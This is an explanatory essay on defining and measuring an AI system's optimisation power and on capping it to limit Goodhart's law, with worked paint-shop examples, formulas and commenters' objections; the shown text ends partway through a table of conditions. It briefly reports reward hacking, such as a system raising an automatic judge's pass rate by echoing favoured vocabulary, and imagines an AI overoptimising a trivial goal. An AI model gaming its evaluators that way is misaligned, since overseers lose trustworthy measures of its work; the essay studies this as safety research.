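# Measuring how strongly an AI system optimises, whatever its goal, and using the measure as a limit

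## What optimisation power is and why one might limit it

Optimisation power is a measure of how strongly a system steers the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering. A chess program, for example, steers the board towards winning positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, set out the idea in a 2008 essay, *Optimization*, using a Toyota Corolla as his example. Almost no arrangement of the car's atoms would be a vehicle, and even rearranging the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. Producing a Corolla therefore means hitting a tiny target in a huge space of possible arrangements. The size of the target relative to that space gives a measure of optimisation power, whatever the target is.

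AI safety researchers want to measure how hard a system pursues its goal because developers cannot be sure that they have given it the right one. With such a measure, developers could perhaps limit how hard the system optimises, so that a mistake in the goal would do less damage. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary entry from a group that studies the theory of agents, reports wide agreement that the concept of optimisation is central to AI safety but no agreement on how to define it. Dovetail uses "optimisation power" only for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, while Yudkowsky uses it for the total.

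### The basic terms

Suppose someone asks an AI system to paint one car pink. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, uses this request to show how a trivial task can go wrong.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from best to worst. The car's owner might put pink first, salmon second and grey last. The ranking leaves open whether salmon is nearly as good as pink or hardly better than grey.

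A *utility function* fills that gap by assigning a number to each outcome, say 1 for pink, 0.6 for salmon and 0 for grey. The owner can then compare gambles, which the ranking alone did not allow. A 70% chance of pink with a 30% chance of grey has an expected utility of 0.7, which beats a certain salmon at 0.6. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If every number is multiplied by 10 and then increased by 5, the gamble still wins, by 12 to 11. Ratios of differences also stay the same, so salmon lies 60% of the way from grey to pink on both scales. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post on attempts to define optimisation power, therefore treats any measure that changes under such rescaling as very questionable.

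A *probability distribution* gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. If the paint shop would otherwise pick one of eight colours at random, with equal chances, each colour has probability 1/8. That distribution can serve as the *baseline*, which describes what would happen without any optimisation.

A *bit* of optimisation is one halving of the baseline probability of doing at least as well. Pink is the best colour and has a baseline probability of 1/8, or three halvings, so a system that guarantees pink has exerted 3 bits. Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, describes a switch that decides whether the world survives. Nobody knows which way it is set, so forcing it to the right position takes one bit. Twenty bits correspond to a baseline probability of about one in a million.

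*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average of how far one distribution P departs from another, Q:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Let Q be the lottery over eight colours, and let P be the distribution for a system that makes the car pink half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven. Then D(P‖Q) is about 0.60 bits, but D(Q‖P) is about 0.46 bits, so one has to state which distribution comes first. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

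A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it has observed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. That conditional probability is the mouse's whole policy. Since policies consist of probabilities, KL divergence can compare them too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses it to measure how far a language model's behaviour after some kind of optimisation is from its original behaviour. If a model drafts n answers and keeps the one that an automatic scorer rates highest, the selected answers diverge from its ordinary ones by at most log n − (n−1)/n nats, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. For eight drafts, the bound is about 1.2 nats, or 1.7 bits.

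### Goodhart's law

The motive for limiting optimisation power is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam marks track knowledge reasonably well until students have strong enough reasons to cheat. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that selecting for a high score on a proxy selects for high true value, but also for cases where the proxy overstates the true value, and a harder search finds larger overstatements. Arbital's example is IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code.

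In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimising a stand-in reward harder lowers the true reward. They built many small simulated worlds (grids, a cliff edge, random and tree-shaped decision problems), drew a true reward at random for each, and made a series of stand-in rewards by mixing in more and more of a second random reward. They then optimised a policy for each stand-in at increasing strength and measured the true reward it earned. In 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose at first and later fell, which they call "common (albeit not universal)". The results show that this reversal can happen without an especially perverse set-up, but random rewards in toy worlds cannot show how often a real developer's goal would fail in this way.

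Language models show the effect as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that the gap between the stand-in score and the true reward grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. Wahi describes a production system whose pass rate on one of an automatic judge's criteria rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after a revised prompt adopted vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision at finding defects did not change.

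An error in the goal need not matter, though. If the stand-in equals the true reward plus a constant, as Wahi points out, it ranks every answer correctly and nobody loses anything by optimising it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more general guarantee. Write S(π) for how well a policy π does by the stated goal and H(π) for how well it does by the intended one, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any available policy. Let π_S be the best policy by the stated goal and π_H the best by the intended one. Then

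$$H(\pi_S)\;\ge\;S(\pi_S)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;S(\pi_H)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;H(\pi_H)-2\varepsilon$$

so even all-out pursuit of the stated goal costs at most 2ε. The guarantee depends on the words "any available policy". Developers check a goal on the cases they can test, and an error that looks small there may be far larger for the policies that a strong optimiser reaches.

How much larger depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that Goodhart's law is very weak if the discrepancy between stand-in and goal follows a normal distribution, where extremes are very rare. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own, then among the top scorers a higher stand-in score goes with a *lower* true value. Building on this, Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously*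 (2025) that because nobody can write the true goal down in mathematics, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy, and so the breaking point can't be found in advance. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, for instance by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity.

I would not take the last steps of that argument as settled, but that is a matter of degree.

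The theorems hold for particular families of distributions. The claim that a general-purpose system's errors have the thicker tail is a judgement about how much of human preference a stand-in leaves out. A developer who cannot locate the breaking point also cannot know that a chosen limit lies below it, which weakens the remedy.

### Mild optimisation, low impact and physical power

A modest goal does not by itself keep a system's efforts modest. If the painting system's utility is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, further pink cars add nothing. But the system can never be quite certain that the car is pink, and a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 still ranks above one that succeeds with probability 0.999. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more probable that at least one is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility.

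Arbital calls the missing property *mild optimisation*. A system with this property paints the car and stops, rather than continuing to work for tiny improvements in its score. The forum LessWrong (2020) classes the idea as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law. Satisficing, which means accepting any plan that scores above a threshold, allows this restraint but does not require it.

The case for mild optimisation rests on the intuition, stated in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that a system needs more optimisation pressure to discover an exploit than to discover the behaviour its developers wanted. That often seems right, but Wahi notes that an exploit can also lie close to a system's ordinary behaviour, where a small change is enough to make the system concentrate on it. The DeepMind document also argues that weaker optimisation restricts all of an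 agent's planning, including the useful part, so it does not expect the added safety to justify the restriction.

Low impact is a separate property that concerns how much of the world changes. A low-impact painter tries to leave everything but the car as it was, but it may still optimise as hard as it can, searching through extreme plans for small further reductions in its impact. If the measure of impact has a subtle flaw, that search is likely to find it. Conversely, a mild optimiser might find an easy plan that happens to fill the galaxies with pink cars. Arbital therefore calls for a system with both properties, which gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it.

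Physical power is what a system could do with the means it has. A bulldozer with a brick on the accelerator can flatten a street without steering towards any goal. Physical power and steering are harder to separate in observed outcomes. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined two computers with identical software locked underground on the moon, with only one having enough energy to get out. Another objected that on Yudkowsky's account a man who loses his limbs becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man loses optimisation power, the ability to shape the world, whereas intelligence is the efficient use of whatever resources one has. A measure of outcomes will therefore fall when someone takes away a system's tools, even though its software and goal stay the same.

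### Two meanings of "independent of the goal"

People who call a measure independent of the goal may mean that it provides a *common scale*, so that someone can supply any goal and get a number comparable with the numbers for other goals. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likens this hope to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures every sort of information in bits. Or they may mean that the measure is *goal-free*, giving a number for a system without anyone supplying a goal.

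The difference matters a great deal for a safety limit. Suppose the painting system has come to pursue hoarding paint. It would score low against the goal of one pink car, even while it optimised strongly for something nobody thought to measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) separates what developers optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. Where the latter is unknown, a common scale cannot be applied, and only a goal-free measure can. MacDermott and colleagues define their measure both for known and for unknown utility functions. Their example of the unknown case is a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing its users' preferences, without a clear idea of the direction.

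The economist Robin Hanson raised a difficulty specific to goal-free measurement under Yudkowsky's essay. If there is no restriction on the possible preferences, one can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some of them. For example, one could explain a random-looking string of thirty coin flips by supposing that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky answers that an observer must use some of the evidence to infer what the system prefers and some to infer how powerful it is. Together, the two inferences must then improve the prediction of further events enough to justify the added complexity. A preference for one particular string, made up after the flips, fails this test because it doesn't help predict the next thirty.

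An observer can sometimes recognise optimisation while knowing almost nothing about its final purpose. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines alien machinery with flexible superconducting cables that carry large currents at high temperature. The cables move electricity extremely well, whatever the aliens use it for.

### Where to measure

One can measure optimisation power from the outcome, from the behaviour that led to it, or from the process or computation behind the behaviour. The results can differ. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world according to the agent's preferences and one that delivers a taco. Judged by outcomes, pressing the first shows vastly more optimisation power, though both are equally easy to press. Behaviour provides information that a single outcome lacks. If someone swaps the buttons and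 the agent still finds the same one, its policy is evidence of a goal.

Looking at the search process brings in its difficulty and the resources it uses. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected to Yudkowsky that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. Another commenter remarked that exhaustive search is usually the best optimiser if one ignores time and resources. Yudkowsky's essay had already suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. A later reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished power, which one observes from outside regardless of how a mind searches, from effort, which depends on the particular search method. For example, a planner that works through millions of plans but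 loses its connection before it can act has put in a lot of effort without changing anything.

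## Counting how improbable the result was

Yudkowsky's measure looks only at the outcome. It needs a preference ordering and a baseline, and the calculation takes three steps. One ranks the outcomes, adds up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one that happened, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the total. For an outcome x and a baseline distribution p, the optimisation power is

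$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2\sum_{y\succeq x}p(y)$$

where y ⪰ x means that y ranks at least as high as x. Yudkowsky first described the sum as a count: the number of states at least as good as the actual one, divided by the number of all states. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the baseline distribution instead, so the sum is simply the probability of doing at least as well by default.

Take the paint shop that picks one of eight colours at random, and suppose the car's owner ranks all eight without ties. The scores are then:

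| Rank of the colour | Baseline probability of doing at least as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (pink) | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| 2nd (salmon) | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| 3rd | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4/8 | 1.00 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 8th (grey) | 8/8 | 0.00 |

The second-best colour scores 2 bits because the shop would have done at least as well a quarter of the time. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, a figure Stuart Armstrong quotes in his 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, where he asks whether anyone has a fully defined version of the measure.

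The ranking has to be consistent. In evolution, one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky accepts in *Optimization* that we can't interpret a process that goes round such a cycle as optimising.

He takes logarithms because the improbabilities get so large. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. With logarithms, the scores from independent tasks also add up. A system that guarantees pink for two cars at two separate shops hits a target with a probability of 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64, so it earns 3 + 3 = 6 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* found this odd. If a machine solves a puzzle with eight possible states and is then given the puzzle again, its power seems to double, though the machine is no better. The commenter suggested calling the bits from a single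 run the optimisation "exerted" and keeping "power" for the average expected over many runs. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly scores an action by averaging over its possible results. A painter that gets pink half the time and salmon the other half averages 2.5 bits.

### What an unsteered outcome scores

A shop that picks its colour at random isn't optimising, but its result still gets a score. Averaging the last column of the table gives 1.09 bits. With a continuous ranking, where ties never happen, the probability of doing at least as well as a randomly drawn outcome is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is then

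$$\int_0^1 -\log_2 u\,du=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\approx 1.44\ \text{bits}$$

Ties in the ranking can only lower this average. Alex Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023) ranks three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because half of all sequences have at least two heads. One head scores 0.19 bits and no heads score 0, so fair flips average 0.82. Altair puts the default at one bit, which is the median for a continuous ranking rather than the mean.

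An extra bit or so hardly matters when scores run into the thousands, but it matters near the bottom of the scale, where a safety limit would have to operate. The worst outcome always scores 0, so a system that reliably turned the car grey would score less than a shop where nobody chose the colour, even though the system completely controlled it.

Altair writes that the average state should perhaps score zero and the worst state less than zero. He expects comparisons between two states to be more useful, so he subtracts the score at the start from the score at the end. Changing the car from the sixth-best colour to the second-best then scores log₂(6/2), or 1.58 bits, undoing the change scores −1.58, and leaving the car alone scores 0. With a fixed baseline, though, this version gives no credit for keeping things as they are. A refrigerator that holds milk at 4°C all week scores zero because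 the milk is cold at both the start and the end, even though it would have gone sour without the refrigerator.

Under the baseline, the chance of scoring b bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵇ, so an unsteered process reaches 20 bits no more than about once in a million tries. Yudkowsky concluded that a highly optimised event is strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter objected that he was repeating a common mistake with p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing unusual is going on. To judge whether an optimiser was present, an observer needs the probability of this particular result with an optimiser, divided by its probability without one. If any optimiser in the area would score at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems correct, and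 it limits what one can infer from a score, but the score itself is still well defined.

### Difficulty, value and resources

Armstrong's main complaint was that the measure captures how improbable a solution is but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits more improbable than the best human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI.

People replying to him thought this was a fact about the problem rather than a fault in the measure. Suppose that solutions have values between 0 and 1, and that half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This explains why many more bits can add little value, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much a system has changed the things people care about. One reply noted that a stock trader who wants dollars and one who wants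 the logarithm of dollars rank all definite outcomes the same way, so they get the same score for the same result, even though they disagree about how much value a second million adds.

The measure also doesn't account for how much computation a task takes. Another commenter on Armstrong's post compared two tasks. In one, the system has to subtract one number from another. In the other, it receives a logical formula and has to choose true or false for each variable so that the whole formula is true. Suppose that in both cases the answer is 300 binary digits long and only one answer works. A random guess would succeed with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, so success at either task earns 300 bits. Any computer can do the subtraction almost instantly, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves every such formula. On these tasks, the measure would give a calculator program the same score as an AI that could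 solve all such formulas quickly, even though the AI would be far more capable.

In 2008, a reader had given Yudkowsky a similar example with two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, which leaves only two solutions (all ones or all zeros) and gives a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Many more files meet that condition, so the score is lower, even though producing the song takes far more intelligence.

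Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees at once that a very short program solves it. The task would be harder than the second for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed. What people find impressive depends on which solutions come easily to them, and he thought one should build that more complicated notion on top of the simple measure of improbability.

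This defence works if the aim is a simple quantity that does not depend on any particular search method, but it gives up on using the quantity to track how capable a system is. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 post, makes that complaint more broadly. According to the post, informal talk about optimisation power is largely about speed and capacity to compute, but attempts to define it never mention computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much computation a problem requires. Its writer also found no clear definition of the term in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One critic of Yudkowsky's measure replied that optimisation power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

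Exhaustive search caused a longer argument, after one reader of Armstrong's post complained that the measure gives full marks to a "brain-dead algorithm". Armstrong answered that the measure uses the outcome that the system actually achieves. If somebody is going to smash the machine in a year and the search takes longer than that, the machine gets nothing done and has an optimisation of zero. (Strictly, it gets whatever score the unsteered outcome happens to have.)

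The reader then pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get different scores, so somebody has to specify the resources. Armstrong agreed that the definition fails for an algorithm in the abstract, but thought it worked for a particular system with its code, hardware and power supply. The reader conceded that the original objection largely failed.

That answer makes the score depend on a system's circumstances as well as on the system itself. In another example from the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about many things that Einstein can't, though nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein. A developer who measured a system in a test environment would likewise have to measure it again after giving it a password, a faster computer or a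 longer deadline.

Yudkowsky measures intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, so he calls evolution stupid by human standards. Human engineers can't yet build a butterfly, but they use vastly less time and material. The result depends on which resource is chosen. In a comment on a 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway suggested measuring bits per second, but noted that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would multiply its score by a billion without making it intelligent.

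Dividing by resources can make a safety limit less effective. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that collects its energy, to power an endless check that the coin is gone. This outcome scores slightly less than one bit, because the coin had about an even chance of not coming up heads anyway. Dividing by the energy used makes the score even smaller. A cap on optimisation power would therefore allow this plan, as would a cap on bits per unit of energy.

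### Choosing the baseline

Several of these disputes are partly about which baseline to use. In the example with two buttons, one for the agent's best possible world and one for a taco, the first button scores far more only if the baseline covers all conceivable worlds, almost none of which are as good as the best one. If the baseline is a random press of one of the two buttons, the first button scores 1 bit and the taco button scores 0, which fits the intuition that both are easy to press.

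The commenter who came up with the buttons saw that a different baseline might fix the measure. A taco is more likely to be found in Berkeley than in a desert, so getting one in the desert would take more optimisation power. But this requires knowing how likely a taco is in each place, and the commenter thought that working out this default distribution was basically the entire problem.

Yudkowsky's simplest version counts every possible state equally, which avoids that work but gives strange results. One comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a list with one outcome where the laws of physics hold and a huge number where they break in different ways. Anything that ranks the outcome where they hold first then looks like a very strong optimiser.

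The size of the list also affects the score when every entry is physically possible. Suppose the task is to compress the human genome by finding a short program that prints it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* remarked that raising the limit on program size from one gigabyte to ten probably makes no difference to the difficulty. With equal counting, however, the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the same program's score, because it takes that many more halvings to narrow the whole list to the programs at least as good.

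So the baseline has to describe what would have happened without the optimiser. Yudkowsky says the measure gives the improbability of an event "in the absence of optimization". Altair's early attempt to formalise the measure used the rate of change of expected utility. *What is optimization power, formally?* calls that attempt promising but inconclusive. Any such attempt has to define exactly what the absence of an optimiser means, which is hard.

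One could imagine the world without the system. For a painting robot, this might mean that the robot vanishes this morning, in which case the car probably stays grey. It might instead mean that nobody ever built the robot. The shop would then have hired a human painter, the car would probably be pink anyway, and the robot would be credited with almost no optimisation. For natural selection, it is unclear what to remove, because selection has no body separate from the organisms it shapes.

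Removing the system also makes outcomes harder to match. A complete description of the final state of the world includes the robot if it exists, so "pink car with a robot beside it" and "pink car with no robot" are different states, and the first has a probability of zero in a world without robots. To get a usable number, one has to ignore the robot and treat the two states as the same outcome. That is easy enough if the owner cares only about the colour of one car. It is much harder if the system changes much of the world, because someone has to decide which differences are part of the outcome and which are just part of the system being there.

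A second possible baseline keeps the system in place but assumes that it does nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* lets the baseline describe what happens if an agent takes no action or some default action. A robot with an off switch has an obvious way to do nothing. For a self-driving car at 100 km/h, doing nothing could mean holding the wheel still, letting go of it or braking to a stop. The first two may end in a crash and the third probably won't, so the choice affects how much credit the car gets for arriving safely.

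Another baseline leaves the system in place and replaces its output with random noise. Suppose that a computer affects the world only through a network link that carries a gigabit per second. Each second it can send any of 2^(1,000,000,000) different signals, and the baseline would give them all the same probability. This would partly separate steering from physical power. A man with damaged nerves cannot raise his arm, but random signals from his brain would not raise it either, so the injury would not lower his score. If the damage is inside his brain, however, the random signals would include some that raise the arm but that he cannot send, so his score would fall even though his paralysis is the same.

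Random output is a poor model of inactivity, though. A car with random controls lurches about and soon hits something. If it would get through a minute undamaged only once in a thousand tries, then leaving the car parked scores about 10 bits for avoiding damage. A system in charge of powerful machinery would therefore score many bits merely for not causing a disaster, whereas random output to a text terminal prints gibberish and changes almost nothing. This baseline also needs a list of the system's output channels, which exists for a computer on a network but not for natural selection.

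Altair's *Introduction to optimization* uses a baseline that can represent what an observer knows. His example is a planet under thick cloud, where space probes land all over the surface and then roll long distances into clusters. For an observer who expected the probes to stay roughly where they landed, the clusters are very improbable and count as many bits of optimisation. An observer who knows that huge craters cover the planet expects the probes to roll downhill, so the same clusters count as very few bits.

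A rocket that carries samples from the planet back to Earth allows a wider choice of baselines, and Altair lists three. The samples might be equally likely to end up anywhere in the volume of space that contains both planets. An observer who knows how much energy the fuel holds might instead give equal probability to all outcomes that release that energy, or consider only orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. The more one assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is. Altair concludes that there is not always a clear, objective way to measure optimisation, because the result depends on what one wants to measure against.

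Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he explains why people dismiss solutions that seem obvious to them. A solution that people find without apparent effort seems probable to them, so they give it little credit, even though a chimpanzee might never find it. If the baseline included ordinary human competence, subtraction would score almost no bits, while a hard logical formula would keep most of its score. This would fix the subtraction example, but it would also make the measure depend on what humans happen to be good at.

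An observer who builds a baseline from their beliefs has to choose correctly which beliefs to set aside. Suppose someone watches a skilled painter paint a car pink. For the baseline, they imagine each brushstroke going in a random direction, but they keep the belief that this painter always finishes the job. The car then comes out pink in the baseline too, and the painter scores zero. To avoid this, the observer has to forget that the painter is competent while remembering everything else about the shop, the paint and the car. It is clear how to do this in a small example, but in a large one, much of what the observer knows about the world may depend on the painter being competent.

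### A fact about the system or about the observer

If the baseline is someone's beliefs, the measure may depend on that person as much as on the system. Garrett Baker raised this worry in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Someone who learns how an agent works will find its outputs less surprising, and so would apparently have to call them less optimised. Someone who wrote an optimisation algorithm would even have to deny that it was one, because they knew what result it would reach.

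Altair replied that the question is how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, and knowing that there is one, or how it works, doesn't change the answer. This answers the objection about the programmer who knows their own algorithm. Baker was still dissatisfied, because he thought a definition using an observer's probabilities could not be fundamental. He argued that nobody would accept a definition of an atom as something that makes the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predict the world well.

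Altair then separated the definition of optimisation from its measure. In his definition, optimisation happens when a system's state moves up an ordering. Yudkowsky's bits measure how much optimisation happens, just as length measures objects without defining what an object is. The commenter with the two buttons thought the comparison failed, because length seems to belong to the object while probabilities belong to whoever is reasoning.

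Altair's candidate for a replacement that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, and he takes this to be a fact about the ice. He thinks a system is being objectively optimised if the complexity of its state is falling, though he was still working through the mathematics when he wrote this. It isn't obvious how this applies to the original examples. A plain block of steel surely has a shorter description than a Toyota Corolla, but melting the car down into a block wouldn't optimise it as a vehicle.

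Another participant in the discussion defended the original measure with the example of a tidying robot. The robot's owner thinks the room would have a probability of only 1/2048 of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. The bits measure the difference between the actual world and a world without the robot, so they don't depend on uncertainty about the robot, and the owner may know exactly how it works. If the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy, the score goes up. The owner only has to avoid a probability of exactly zero, which would give an infinite score.

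The button commenter answered that a person who knew everything would know that the robot tidies the room, and would see no real possibility that it wouldn't. The imagined alternative therefore seems to disappear as one learns more. The robot's defender replied that the alternative is a fixed point of comparison, and that learning more about the actual world can increase the distance between the two as well as reduce it. Anyone who dislikes imaginary worlds can instead run a controlled experiment, recording what happens when the robot enters a messy room, then setting up the same room again and recording what happens without the robot.

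The experiment is the best answer in this exchange because it lets people with different beliefs settle their disagreement. Suppose a flatmate thinks the room had a 1/16 chance of becoming tidy by itself, since visitors sometimes clear up. The flatmate would then give the robot only 4 bits for the same work. Observing a few hundred rooms without robots would show whose estimate was closer to the truth.

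Experiments cannot support large scores. If a thousand rooms without robots all stay untidy, one can be 95% confident that the chance of tidiness is below about 0.3%, which shows only that the robot's score is at least 8.4 bits. Showing that it is at least 20 bits would take about three million rooms. Discussions of powerful AI involve scores in the thousands or billions of bits. Nobody can observe the baseline for scores that large, so they have to be calculated from a model of what would have happened without the AI.

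The experimenter also has to decide how the rooms differ, and that choice is part of the baseline. If the rooms were exactly identical and physics were deterministic, every room without a robot would end in the same state, and the measured probability of tidiness would be 0 or 1. To get a probability in between, the rooms must vary in their mess, their visitors or the length of time before anyone checks.

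## Using utilities instead of rankings, and the impossibility result

Even with an agreed baseline, Yudkowsky's measure in bits doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published by Matt MacDermott, suggests that the second-best of three outcomes should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best.

The lost information matters most when an action has uncertain results. MacDermott and a co-author gave a counterexample in an August 2023 follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures*. In terms of paint, suppose a shop picks grey, salmon or pink with equal chances, and the owner values them at 0, 3 and 4. One painter always delivers salmon. Another tosses a coin to choose between pink and grey.

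| | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always salmon | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| Pink or grey on a coin toss | 2.00 | 0.79 |
| The shop left to itself | 2.33 | 0.72 |

The coin-tosser scores highest, followed by the shop left to itself and then the reliable painter, which is the reverse of the owner's order of preference. This happens because grey, salmon and pink earn 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, so averaging the bits puts salmon 37% of the way from grey to pink, whereas the owner puts it at 75%.

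No other formula that uses only the ranking can fix this. If salmon were worth 1 instead of 3, the ranking would be the same but the coin toss would be the better choice. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested subtracting the bits that an action would earn if its own distribution served as the baseline. Always salmon then scores 0.58, the coin toss 0.29 and the shop left to itself 0. This puts always salmon and the coin toss in the right order when salmon is worth 3, but the scores are the same when salmon is worth 1 and the coin toss should score higher.

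### Three attempts to include utilities

MacDermott first tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome, w. The score then depends on how much of the baseline's expected utility, counted upwards from w, comes from outcomes at least as good as x:

$$\mathrm{OP}_w(x)=-\log_2\frac{\sum_{y\succeq x}p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}{\sum_{y}p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}$$

Rescaling the utilities does not change this fraction. In the example, pink supplies 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. Salmon and pink together supply all of it, so salmon scores 0. The middle one of three outcomes always scores 0 under this formula, however good it is, because the worst outcome adds nothing to either sum. The repair therefore fails in the case that motivated it, because the coin toss still beats always choosing salmon, by 0.40 bits to 0.

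The two posts reject the formula for a different reason. Adding a terrible outcome to the list changes every score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening with or without the painter. *Optimisation Measures* says this can make the score arbitrarily small. The objection is right that an impossible outcome shouldn't matter, but adding one raises the scores instead. An impossible outcome worth −1000 raises salmon from 0 to 0.58 bits and pink from 0.81 to 1.58. The worse the impossible outcome is, the less the differences between the real ones count, so the scores approach Yudkowsky's and the formula loses the improvement it was meant to make.

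A reader suggested measuring from the status quo instead. If the status quo means the baseline's expected utility, the denominator is zero, because the gains and losses around an average cancel out.

For his 2012 measure, based on the rate of change of expected utility, Altair wanted optimisation power to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls, and he wanted constant power to produce exponential growth. He tentatively divided the rate of change by the absolute value of expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* adapts this to a comparison between a baseline p and the distribution p_a that an action a produces:

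$$\mathrm{OP}_{A}=\frac{E_{p_a}[u]-E_p[u]}{|E_p[u]|}$$

The painter who always delivers salmon scores (3 − 2.33)/2.33, or 0.29. If the owner adds 10 to every utility, which changes none of their choices, the score drops to 0.05. If the baseline's expected utility is zero, the formula divides by zero. Altair wondered whether an optimiser has a natural zero, the point at which it has no resources left to act with. That might suit a system that needs energy and hardware, but the owner's preferences about paint don't determine such a point.

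John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, connected utilities with bits through codes. Morse code gives common letters short signals. Similarly, one can design a code that gives outcomes with high utility short descriptions, so that maximising expected utility is the same as making the average description as short as possible. With base-2 logarithms, one gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u(x), and an ideal code for those probabilities has description lengths of

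$$L(x)=\log_2\Big(\sum_y 2^{u(y)}\Big)-u(x)$$

In the example, grey takes 4.64 bits to describe, salmon 1.64 and pink 0.64. Compared with leaving the shop to itself, always choosing salmon shortens the description by 0.67 bits on average, and the coin toss lengthens it by 0.33. The signs are right, but these numbers are just the differences in expected utility, so doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 raises the reduction for salmon to 1.33 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts that Wentworth's equivalence is exact but concludes that it doesn't provide a useful measure of optimisation power.

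One commenter suspected that the scale of a utility function might mean something, because real systems may choose better options with higher probability rather than always taking the best one. The scale would then represent how large a difference in utility must be to affect the system's choices. Someone replied by asking how anyone would find that scale, which seems the right question. Finding it would require observing the system's choices, so the scale could not come from the goal alone.

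### Seven conditions for a measure

After these failures, *Optimisation Measures* lists the desired properties of a measure. It assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, and that a measure OP takes the baseline p, the distribution p_a and the utility function u, and returns a number.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | OP is continuous in p, p_a and u | Tiny changes to the inputs don't make the score jump |
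| Invariance under positive scaling | OP(p, p_a, αu) = OP(p, p_a, u) for α > 0 | The unit of utility doesn't matter |
| Invariance under translation | OP(p, p_a, u + β) = OP(p, p_a, u) | The zero of utility doesn't matter |
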